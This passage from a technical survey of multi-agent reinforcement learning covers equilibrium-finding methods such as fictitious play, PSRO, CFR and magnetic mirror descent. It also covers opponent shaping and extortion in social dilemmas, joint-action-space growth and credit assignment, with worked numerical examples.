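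The theorem has important exceptions. Uncoupled rules that converge exist for two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, and for correlated equilibria in general. The theorem also covers only rules that respond to the current strategies. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises, whenever one exists.

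Search of this kind can be very slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that when $n$ players have two actions each, any uncoupled procedure needs exponentially many rounds in $n$ to guarantee even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Giving the rule some internal memory, for example to anticipate how payoffs will change, helps in some games. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), a suitable rule can stabilise any given random equilibrium, but every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and a shared equilibrium. The players affect one another in a different pattern in each game, and a rule that can reach the equilibrium in one can't reach it in the other.

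Centralised training can overcome the lack of information, since the trainer has access to every agent's rewards and can use them all in each update. The computational limits remain, because PPAD-hardness applies even when the whole payoff table is known.

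## Methods for learning with conflicting rewards

Learners with opposed rewards tend to keep cycling through strategies, as in matching pennies. Learners whose rewards only partly conflict often settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most methods address only one of these problems.

### Stopping the cycle in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. If $U_1$ is player 1's expected return, then

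$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left[ \max_{\pi_1'} U_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2') \right]$$

Exploitability is what a worst-case opponent wins on average if it plays half its games in each role, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a pair of policies that always play rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats them every time. Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game for the best response, which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes as feasible only in small games. In larger games, researchers train an opponent and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more.

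In plain self-play, an agent trains against its own latest policy, and exploitability can stay high forever. The best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Four families of methods try to prevent this:

| Method | What it adds to self-play | Policy that approaches equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Trains against the average of all past policies | The average |
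| Double oracle and PSRO | Stores past policies and trains against an equilibrium mixture of them | The mixture |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Stores the total regret for each action at each decision point | The average |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Penalises distance from a reference policy and from the previous policy | The latest |

### Training against past policies

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player's next policy is a best response to the average of the other's past policies. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both open with rock and repeat their last action when two actions are tied. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. They never stop cycling, but each run makes up a smaller share of the history, so the average policy approaches playing each action a third of the time. Its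 exploitability is 0.13 after 46 rounds and 0.03 after 631.

In games with several steps, the average must weight each policy by how often it reaches a situation. Suppose one past policy always reaches a certain betting decision and raises, while another would call there but always folds earlier. The average policy should always raise there, since only the first policy reaches that decision. One way to do this is to pick one past policy at random at the start of each game and follow it to the end.

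Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, replaces the stored policies with two networks:

1. The agent plays most games with its average-policy network and the rest, typically 10%, with its best-response network.
2. It stores all its experience in a replay buffer and trains the best-response network on it with deep Q-learning.
3. Whenever the best-response network is playing, the agent also stores the chosen actions in a second buffer, which keeps a random sample of everything ever put into it.
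4. The average-policy network learns to imitate the actions in the second buffer.

The replay buffer should be fairly short, because experience against old opponents becomes outdated. The second buffer, however, needs old data because it has to represent the whole history.

Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, chooses more carefully which past policies to train against. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a 2017 method by Lanctot and colleagues, is its deep-learning version. It repeats four steps:

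1. Play all the stored policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's only choice is which stored policy to use.
3. Train a new policy with reinforcement learning against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add it to the store.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the first stored policy is rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper is the equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper, so the next new policy is scissors. Once all three are stored, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no policy beats it. In general, no stored policy can beat the equilibrium mixture, so any policy that does must be new. Other mixtures don't guarantee this. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) explains that weighting all stored policies equally amounts to fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest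 gives plain self-play.

Each new policy in PSRO requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and in the worst case the method has to go through every deterministic policy in the game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives examples with 100 actions per player in which several common ways of choosing the mixture of stored policies are slow. A better choice reaches equilibrium quickly in the same games, but it uses payoff information from beyond the stored policies. As more policies are stored, a fixed number of training games per new policy leaves fewer games against each stored opponent, so the new policy may do badly against some.

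### Minimising regret at each decision

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, applies regret matching separately at every information set instead of computing best responses. An information set contains all the situations that look the same to the player, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards.

Let $v_i^t(I, a)$ be player $i$'s expected return in round $t$ from taking action $a$ at information set $I$, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to $I$ if player $i$ tried to get there. Let $v_i^t(I)$ be the same quantity for the current policy. The player then updates

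$$R_i^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v_i^t(I,a) - v_i^t(I) \right], \qquad \pi_i^{T+1}(a \mid I) = \frac{\max(0, R_i^T(I,a))}{\sum_{a'} \max(0, R_i^T(I,a'))}$$

and chooses uniformly if no regret is positive. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) sets out the same steps.

Suppose a poker player can call or fold, and chance and the opponent lead to this decision 20% of the time. Calling would earn 1 and folding −1, and the player currently does each half the time, for an average of 0. The regrets are 0.2 for calling and −0.2 for folding, so next time the player always calls. By then the opponent has changed its strategy, so chance and the opponent lead to this decision 50% of the time, and calling earns −3. The regret for folding rises by $0.5 \times (-1 - (-3)) = 1$ to 0.8, while the regret for calling stays at 0.2, so the player then folds 80% of the time.

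A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at all information sets. If the average regret at every information set approaches zero, so does the player's average regret over the whole game. When this holds for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran several tabular methods for 512 iterations on a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Exploitability was 0.287 for fictitious play, 0.016 for CFR, and 0.0004 for a CFR variant that discounts older regrets.

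CFR is harder to combine with deep learning. The basic algorithm walks through the game tree and evaluates every action, which requires a model of the game. An agent that learns only from games it has played has to correct for the actions it didn't take, so it divides each game's payoff by the probability of that line of play. A line of play with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, and a network has trouble learning from such noisy targets. ESCHER, a method from 2023, avoids these weights by learning a value function. But it has to explore with a fixed policy, and a uniformly random one may rarely reach the situations that matter.

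### Penalising change

The first three families all need an average or a mixture of many policies. Regularised methods instead change the objective so that the latest policy converges. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, updates a policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

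Here $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the "magnet", which is often uniform. The second keeps each policy update small.

Matching pennies shows how the magnet stops the spiral. Let $x$ and $y$ be the log-odds of heads for the two players, which are zero at the equilibrium. Near it, the update with a uniform magnet is

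$$x' = \frac{x + \eta y}{1 + \alpha\eta}, \qquad y' = \frac{y - \eta x}{1 + \alpha\eta}$$

so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\alpha\eta)^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no magnet, the distance squared grows by 1% a step. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it shrinks by about 3%.

The drawback is a bias towards the magnet. This bias isn't visible in matching pennies because the equilibrium and the magnet are both uniform. Suppose player 1 wins 3 instead of 1 when both choose heads. At equilibrium, both players choose heads a third of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, MMD settles where player 1 chooses heads 36% of the time and player 2 31%, with an exploitability of 0.045. With $\alpha = 1$, it settles at 47% and 31%, with an exploitability of 0.155.

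A remedy is to move the magnet. Once the policies settle, they become the new reference and training continues. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each round runs to convergence, the policies get strictly closer to an equilibrium every round and converge to one, provided that the game has an equilibrium in the interior of the policy space. The paper's practical algorithm lacks this guarantee because it takes a limited number of policy-gradient steps per round. An earlier method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), also updates its reference policy but puts the penalty into the rewards.

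### Do policy gradients need the game theory?

MMD resembles ordinary policy-gradient methods. Like MMD, PPO raises expected return and limits the size of each update. It also usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards random policies much as a uniform magnet does. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that PPO and similar methods, if properly tuned, would do at least as well as deep methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

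Testing this took games that were large enough to need deep learning but small enough for exact exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute it in under two minutes for five games:

| Game | States | Information states | Player 1's value at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
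| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Liar's Dice, players bid on how many dice show a certain face and can call the last bid a lie. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "dark" and "phantom" games hide each player's moves from the other. A player who tries to move to an occupied cell can try again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

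They tested seven algorithms: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, MMD, PPO, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 random sets of hyperparameters with three random seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. They then ran the best five sets with ten new seeds each. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took over 345,000 CPU hours.

None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the three generic policy-gradient methods, which did about as well as one another. ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. PSRO did poorly apart from occasional success in Dark Hex. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to the policy-gradient methods, but usually did worse. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

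The successful PPO agents were in effect regularised, so their results don't show that plain self-play is enough. The best entropy coefficients, which set the size of the bonus for randomness, were between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01, so many earlier PPO baselines may have had too little regularisation to stop cycling.

CFR is far more precise than MMD when its tables fit in memory and the rules are known. In a check of Rudolph and colleagues' code, their MMD agents reached approximate exploitabilities of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, while discounted CFR with full tables reached 0.0004 and 0.001.

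The comparison has other limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar. Dark Hex doesn't test whether an agent can randomise, since the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. This may be why PSRO sometimes solved it. The study included only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not the many later variants of each. The tuning varied most settings by at most a factor of eight from their defaults, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. In another test, giving PSRO more training games per new policy made it worse, perhaps because this left time for fewer policies.

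### Replies and follow-ups

NFSP and PSRO may have done worse in the earlier comparison because they used deep Q-learning for their best responses, while the other methods used policy gradients. Yu, Liu and colleagues gave both methods PPO best responses and tested them on seven games, including the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. NFSP and PSRO still often converged more slowly than NashPG, and in some games they failed to match the regularised methods. This supports the earlier result on two of its five games.

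The same study suggests that R-NaD's weakness was its policy update rule. Replacing that rule with PPO worsened results in the smallest poker games but greatly improved them in larger games, where the modified version performed nearly as well as NashPG. NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than MMD, as expected from removing the magnet's bias. In head-to-head play, NashPG clearly beat MMD at poker, but the differences in Liar's Dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero.

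*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies a weakness in PPO, which estimates an action's advantage partly from what happens later in the game. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. At equilibrium, player 1's choice makes no difference, but every sampled game ends in 1 or −1, so the estimated advantage of that choice is pure noise even if the critic is perfect. This noise doesn't fade during training, because the equilibrium policy stays random. Their method, VRPO, learns the value of each action and averages over what the players might do later, which gives the correct advantage of 0.

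VRPO had at least 15% lower exploitability than four tuned policy-gradient baselines in Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games. Those baselines also did better than the ones in the 2025 study, which suggests that policy-gradient methods can do better than that study reported. But Fan and Farina didn't test the other families, and their work isn't an independent replication because Farina also co-wrote the 2025 study.

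Other work questions how far the result extends. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the earlier benchmarks involve little or no exploration with sparse rewards, and offers longer games in which useful rewards are hard to find. In *BluffJAX* (2026), PPO and a Q-learning method both struggled in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. The suggested reason is that good play requires a random policy, which explains the Q-learner's trouble better than PPO's, since PPO can represent such a policy. Neither paper shows the older families doing better, so PPO with strong regularisation is a sensible first choice in games like the five above. Whether it is also a sensible first choice in other games remains an open question.

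### Shaping how the other agent learns

These methods look for an equilibrium, which is a good goal in a two-player zero-sum game because all equilibria give a player the same return. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where always defecting is an equilibrium, agents also need a way to reach a better one. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), has each agent account for how its policy affects what the other learns.

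An ordinary learner moves its parameters $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $U_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a gradient step of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} U_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and maximises its return after that step:

$$U_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx U_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} U_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

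The step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can differentiate through it. To focus on how agent 1 shapes the other agent's learning, Foerster and colleagues leave out the effect of $\theta_1$ on $\nabla_{\theta_2} U_1$. The update is then

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta \left[ \nabla_{\theta_1} U_1 + \eta \left( \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} U_2 \right) \nabla_{\theta_2} U_1 \right]$$

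The last factor is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy. The matrix before it shows how agent 1 can influence that change.

In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed a half, so that $U_1 = 4xy$ and $U_2 = -4xy$. The extra term is $-16\eta x$ for player 1 and $-16\eta y$ for player 2, which moves both towards equilibrium. With both step sizes at 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4% a step, whereas it grows by 4% with ordinary gradient steps.

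In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping discourages cooperation. Suppose the rewards are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other agent. The extra term is then always negative, because the more agent 1 cooperates, the more agent 2 gains by defecting.

This changes if agent 1 can remember the last round. Suppose it cooperates with probability $c$ if agent 2 cooperated in that round and $d$ if agent 2 defected, while agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$. All three probabilities start at 0.5, and each agent cares about its long-run average reward. The ordinary gradient is −0.75 for both $c$ and $d$, so an ordinary learner lowers both. LOLA adds $10.5\eta$ to the gradient for $c$ and $-14\eta$ to the gradient for $d$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the totals are 0.3 and −2.15, so agent 1 learns to reward cooperation and punish defection.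 Once the difference between $c$ and $d$ is large enough, agent 2 earns more by cooperating.

This is close to tit-for-tat, which Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents usually learned. Their game gave each agent a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per step and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. With gradients estimated from play, LOLA agents averaged −1.17.

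"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tested neural networks in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

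LOLA was one of the first general learning methods to find tit-for-tat, but it requires agent 1 to have agent 2's policy, rewards, learning rule and step size, or good estimates of them. LOLA uses the other agent's rewards, so it isn't an uncoupled rule and the impossibility theorem for such rules doesn't apply to it. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this inconsistent and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA can also push agents away from stable outcomes they have already reached.

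### Later shaping methods

Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, doesn't simulate the other agent's learning step. It assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. Under these assumptions, shaping reduces to replacing the advantage in a policy-gradient update with

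$$A_1^*(t) = A_1(t) + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_1(k) \right) A_2(t)$$

If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and agent 1 favours actions that benefit agent 2. If the sum is negative, it favours actions that hurt agent 2. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and $\beta\gamma = 0.5$. If the sum is 2, the new advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 2$, so agent 1 learns to help. If the sum is −2, the new advantage is −4.

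Duque and colleagues show that LOLA's extra term has a similar form under certain conditions. Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them. The method combines easily with PPO and needs no second derivatives, but agent 1 has to estimate agent 2's advantages, which requires knowing agent 2's rewards. In a negotiation test, Duque and colleagues made both agents' values public so that this knowledge wouldn't unfairly favor their method over PPO. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This avoids LOLA's instability, but it also means the term doesn't push agents away from an equilibrium in which both always defect.

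*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) introduces a way to train an agent to shape how others learn without access to their policies or learning rules. Each training episode for the shaping agent covers many ordinary episodes, during which the other agents play $B$ games in parallel, update their policies, and play again. The shaping agent keeps the whole sequence in memory, so it can observe the others learning. If their learning rules stay fixed, the shaping agent faces a single-agent problem.

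The key step is assigning credit correctly. An action affects only its own game until the next update, then affects all $B$ games because the other agents have learned from it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each action with $1/B$ of the remaining reward in its own game's current episode, plus the average reward over all $B$ games in later episodes. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode, which obscures the action's effect on the other agents' learning. Agents trained with the new method learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas and in a harder one where actions take many steps. The method's assumption is less obvious than LOLA's. The shaping agent doesn't have to know the other agents' learning rule, but it has to watch them learn from scratch many times, which is easy in simulation and hard with real competitors.

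Since then, researchers have applied shaping to larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training drives language models towards greedy behaviour in social dilemmas, and uses Advantage Alignment to train them to cooperate in ways that others can't exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for more than two agents, with one extra term for each other agent.

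### Shaping as extortion

An agent that can teach others to cooperate can also teach them to accept a bad deal. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how to do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the rewards of 3, 1, 5 and 0 from above, suppose agent 1 cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability that agent 1 cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
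| Only agent 1 cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only agent 2 cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If agent 2 always defects, both agents end up with 1 per round. Agent 2's best response is to always cooperate, which earns it 1.91 per round on average while agent 1 gets 3.73. Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1's gain over mutual defection is three times agent 2's. A learner that maximises only its own reward will learn to cooperate despite this unequal split.

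*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) provides evidence that learned shaping can go further and exploit flaws in how another agent learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a language-model agent trained to shape another first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly. The other agent ended up with an average reward of 0.1, less than it would have got from mutual defection. The shaper was exploiting flaws in the other agent's learning, since always defecting would have protected that agent.

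Shaping an opponent's learning can benefit both agents. In Foerster and colleagues' game, two ordinary learners earned −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent replaced one of them, it earned −1.28 and the remaining ordinary learner earned −1.54. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so both sides had a reason to adopt LOLA. A version that anticipated LOLA's own update gained nothing by doing so. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based opponents and expected that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

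### No-regret learning inside a search

The methods so far target either zero-sum games or social dilemmas. NN-CCE, which Yu and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on tree search, is meant for cooperative, competitive and mixed games alike. It looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) at each state, as follows:

1. The agents play a number of games, each with at most $H$ steps, and store the states they visit.
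2. Starting with the last step, a network for each player learns the value of every joint action at that step.
3. At each stored state, all the players run a no-regret algorithm called EXP-IX against one another, with the network supplying the results.
4. The average results become the values of those states, and the network for the previous step learns from them.
5. After reaching the first step, each agent trains a policy network on the policies found at all the states.

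In EXP-IX, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. If the chosen action had probability $p$ and brought a loss of $\ell$, the player multiplies that action's weight by $e^{-\eta \hat\ell}$, where $\hat\ell = \ell/(p + \xi)$ is an estimate of the loss. Dividing by $p$ makes up for how rarely the player tries an unlikely action, and the small constant $\xi$ keeps the estimate from becoming huge when $p$ is small.

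Working backwards one step at a time has a sound basis, because the hardness results for stationary policies don't apply to policies that can change with the time step. However, the agents lose part of the benefit during play because they choose independently and can't reproduce the correlation that distinguishes a CCE from a Nash equilibrium. Yu and colleagues concede in an appendix that independent policies can't coordinate like a joint policy, which makes a team easier to exploit. The published pseudocode also returns the final weights, although the no-regret guarantee applies to the average over all rounds.

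In a six-card version of Goofspiel, NN-CCE won 70% of games against PSRO, 62% against a variant called JPSRO, and 91% against CFR. The last result reflects the weakness of that CFR agent more than the strength of NN-CCE. Goofspiel is symmetric, so a policy near equilibrium should roughly break even at worst, and this one was probably far from converged. Across nine competitive scenarios in particle worlds, football and StarCraft, NN-CCE won 60% to 85% of games against MADDPG. In six cooperative football scenarios, it had a higher success rate than MAPPO in four and a slightly lower one in two, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. None of these tests measured exploitability or the distance from a CCE.

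Yu and colleagues first say that their method directly addresses conflicting objectives and "touches upon" non-stationarity, then say in the next paragraph that it addresses all four difficulties. The first description is more accurate. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a well-defined goal when rewards conflict, but it may be a bad outcome, and the method has no way to select a good one. No-regret learning also copes with opponents that change during the search. After training, however, NN-CCE can meet agents that follow a different equilibrium, and Yu and colleagues found that its performance then depended on chance.

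The claim about the number of joint actions is weaker. Each policy network has outputs for only one agent's actions, but the value networks have one input for every joint action. With five agents and ten actions each, that is 100,000 inputs. No-regret learning leads to a CCE with any number of players, which is an advantage over methods built for two-player zero-sum games. But NN-CCE needs up to one value network for each player at each time step, and all its competitive tests had two sides.

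## How the joint action space grows and what the growth costs

If agent $i$ has $|A_i|$ actions, the number of joint actions is the product

$$|A_1| \times |A_2| \times \dots \times |A_N|$$

which is $|A|^N$ when all $N$ agents have $|A|$ actions each. Herrmann and Abel, in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of robots that gather items on a grid. Each robot can move in four directions, collect an item or do nothing, which gives it six actions:

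| Robots | Joint actions | Average number of random tries to see them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 150 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Jin and colleagues consider ten agents with ten actions each. This gives 10 billion joint actions, already too many for algorithms whose data needs grow in proportion to the number of joint actions.

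### Where the count matters

Central Q-learning stores a value for every joint action in every state. At four bytes per value, the values for a single state take up about 240 megabytes with ten robots and 15 petabytes with twenty. The number of states also grows with the number of robots if a state includes their positions. On an 11-by-11 grid, two robots have about 15,000 combinations of positions, and ten have more than 10²⁰. The growth in states also affects methods that store only one value per state.

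Each Q-learning update also needs the highest value among all joint actions in the next state. If the values can follow any pattern, the learner has to check every one, since the last could be the highest. At a billion checks per second, one update for twenty robots would take about 42 days. If a central policy has one output per joint action and 64 units in its last hidden layer, its output layer needs about 3.9 billion weights for ten robots.

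A critic can avoid this growth by taking actions as inputs. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, whose critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. Its inputs then grow only linearly with the number of agents. The inputs to MADDPG's critic also grow linearly, and Lowe and colleagues suggest limiting them to nearby agents if that is still too much. Separate policies don't grow at all, because each one covers only its own agent's actions.

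| Ten agents with six actions each | Size |
|---|---|
| Table of joint values | 60,466,176 entries per state |
| Maximisation over joint actions | 60,466,176 values to compare |
| Central policy with one output per joint action | 60,466,176 outputs |
| COMA's critic | 54 inputs for the other agents' actions, 6 outputs |
| Separate policies | 6 outputs each |

A small critic can still be inaccurate. In a million steps, ten robots can try at most 1.7% of their joint actions, even if they stay in one state, so the network has to estimate the values of the rest. Its estimates can be accurate if the reward is roughly the sum of the robots' individual contributions, or if each robot affects only its neighbours. They will be poor if the rewards are as irregular as in the climbing game, where changing one agent's action can turn a reward of 11 into −30.

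The small critic doesn't make the maximisation easier either, since there are still 60 million inputs to compare. Actor-critic methods skip this search by letting each actor improve its own action. As in the climbing game, they may then stop at a joint action that no agent can improve alone.

### Exploration

The last column of the first table uses a formula from *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021). If all agents choose at random, each of the $M = |A|^N$ joint actions is equally likely at every step. Once $k-1$ of them have occurred, the next step brings a new one with probability $(M-k+1)/M$, so the average wait is $M/(M-k+1)$ steps. Adding up the waits gives

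$$M\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M\right) > M \ln M = N\,|A|^N \ln |A|$$

Agents rarely need to try every joint action, though. Finding one particular joint action takes $M$ random tries on average, but if the reward depends on the actions of only $k$ agents, finding the right combination takes $|A|^k$. If two particular robots must make the right moves together, they need 36 tries on average, regardless of the size of the team.

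*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a game in which two agents have $l$ actions each, but only one agent's action affects the reward. Searching each agent's actions separately finds the highest reward in at most $2l$ steps, while searching the joint actions can take up to $l^2 - l + 1$. With 100 actions per agent, these limits are 200 and 9,901 steps. But the joint search takes 9,901 steps only if it tries every joint action with a lower reward first. One in every $l$ joint actions earns the highest reward, so random search would find one in about 100 steps on average.

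Exploration is harder when agents mostly repeat what they have already learned. If each agent picks at random from six actions 10% of the time, it tries any particular alternative on about 1 step in 60. If five agents can improve only by switching to five particular new actions at once, they will do so about once in 778 million steps.

Agents that explore separately can also duplicate one another's work. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tested this with simulated rovers in tasks where rewards were rare and several rovers had to work together. Rovers that received a bonus for their unique contribution to the team's exploration covered more ground than rovers that received one for varying their own behaviour, and performed better regardless of how many rovers a task required. Combining the two bonuses helped when there were more tasks to find,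 but helped less when the main difficulty was coordination.

### More agents without more joint actions

The number of joint actions grows exponentially only if each new agent brings its own actions, as a new robot does. In the Agents Lab post, Albrecht gives the counterexample of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with $k$ possible values. The plant has $k^{1000}$ possible settings, however many agents share the work. If $N$ agents control equal numbers of variables, each has $k^{1000/N}$ actions, and

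$$\left(k^{1000/N}\right)^N = k^{1000}$$

If 1,000 variables can each take two values, there are about 10³⁰¹ joint actions. If ten agents split the variables equally, each agent has about 10³⁰ actions, and with a hundred agents each has only 1,024. Splitting the variables among more agents makes each agent's choice easier, which Herrmann and Abel give as one reason to use multi-agent learning, but the agents then have to coordinate their choices. Albrecht recommends that papers claim exponential growth only for the kinds of application where it occurs.

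### Credit assignment

Agents that share a reward also have to work out how much each of them contributed to it. In an example from Herrmann and Abel, robots have skill levels and can collect an item if the levels of the robots next to it add up to at least the item's level. Two level-1 robots stand next to a level-2 item, and a third robot stands somewhere else. All three try to collect the item at the same step and each receives a reward of 1, so a simple policy-gradient learner makes that action more likely for all three, even though the third did not help. The third robot can learn from many repetitions that its action made no difference, but this takes longer the more the reward varies with what the others do.

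One solution is to reward only the robots that took part. Foerster and colleagues object that individual rewards are often unavailable in cooperative tasks and may not encourage an agent to make sacrifices for the team. Good local rewards can greatly reduce the data needed where they exist. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proved that algorithms relying only on a global reward need, in the worst case, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With local rewards, the number of examples some algorithms need grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

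Another solution is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$:

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r(s, (a_{-i}, c_i))$$

If the default is to do nothing, the two robots next to the item each get $1 - 0 = 1$ and the third gets $1 - 1 = 0$. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward. Calculating $D_i$ usually takes an extra simulation for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default action. Difference rewards can also give no agent any credit. If all three robots stood next to the item, each would get 0, because the other two could have collected it.

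COMA avoids the default action and the extra simulations. It uses a centralised critic to compare the agent's action with the average over all the actions its policy might have chosen, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

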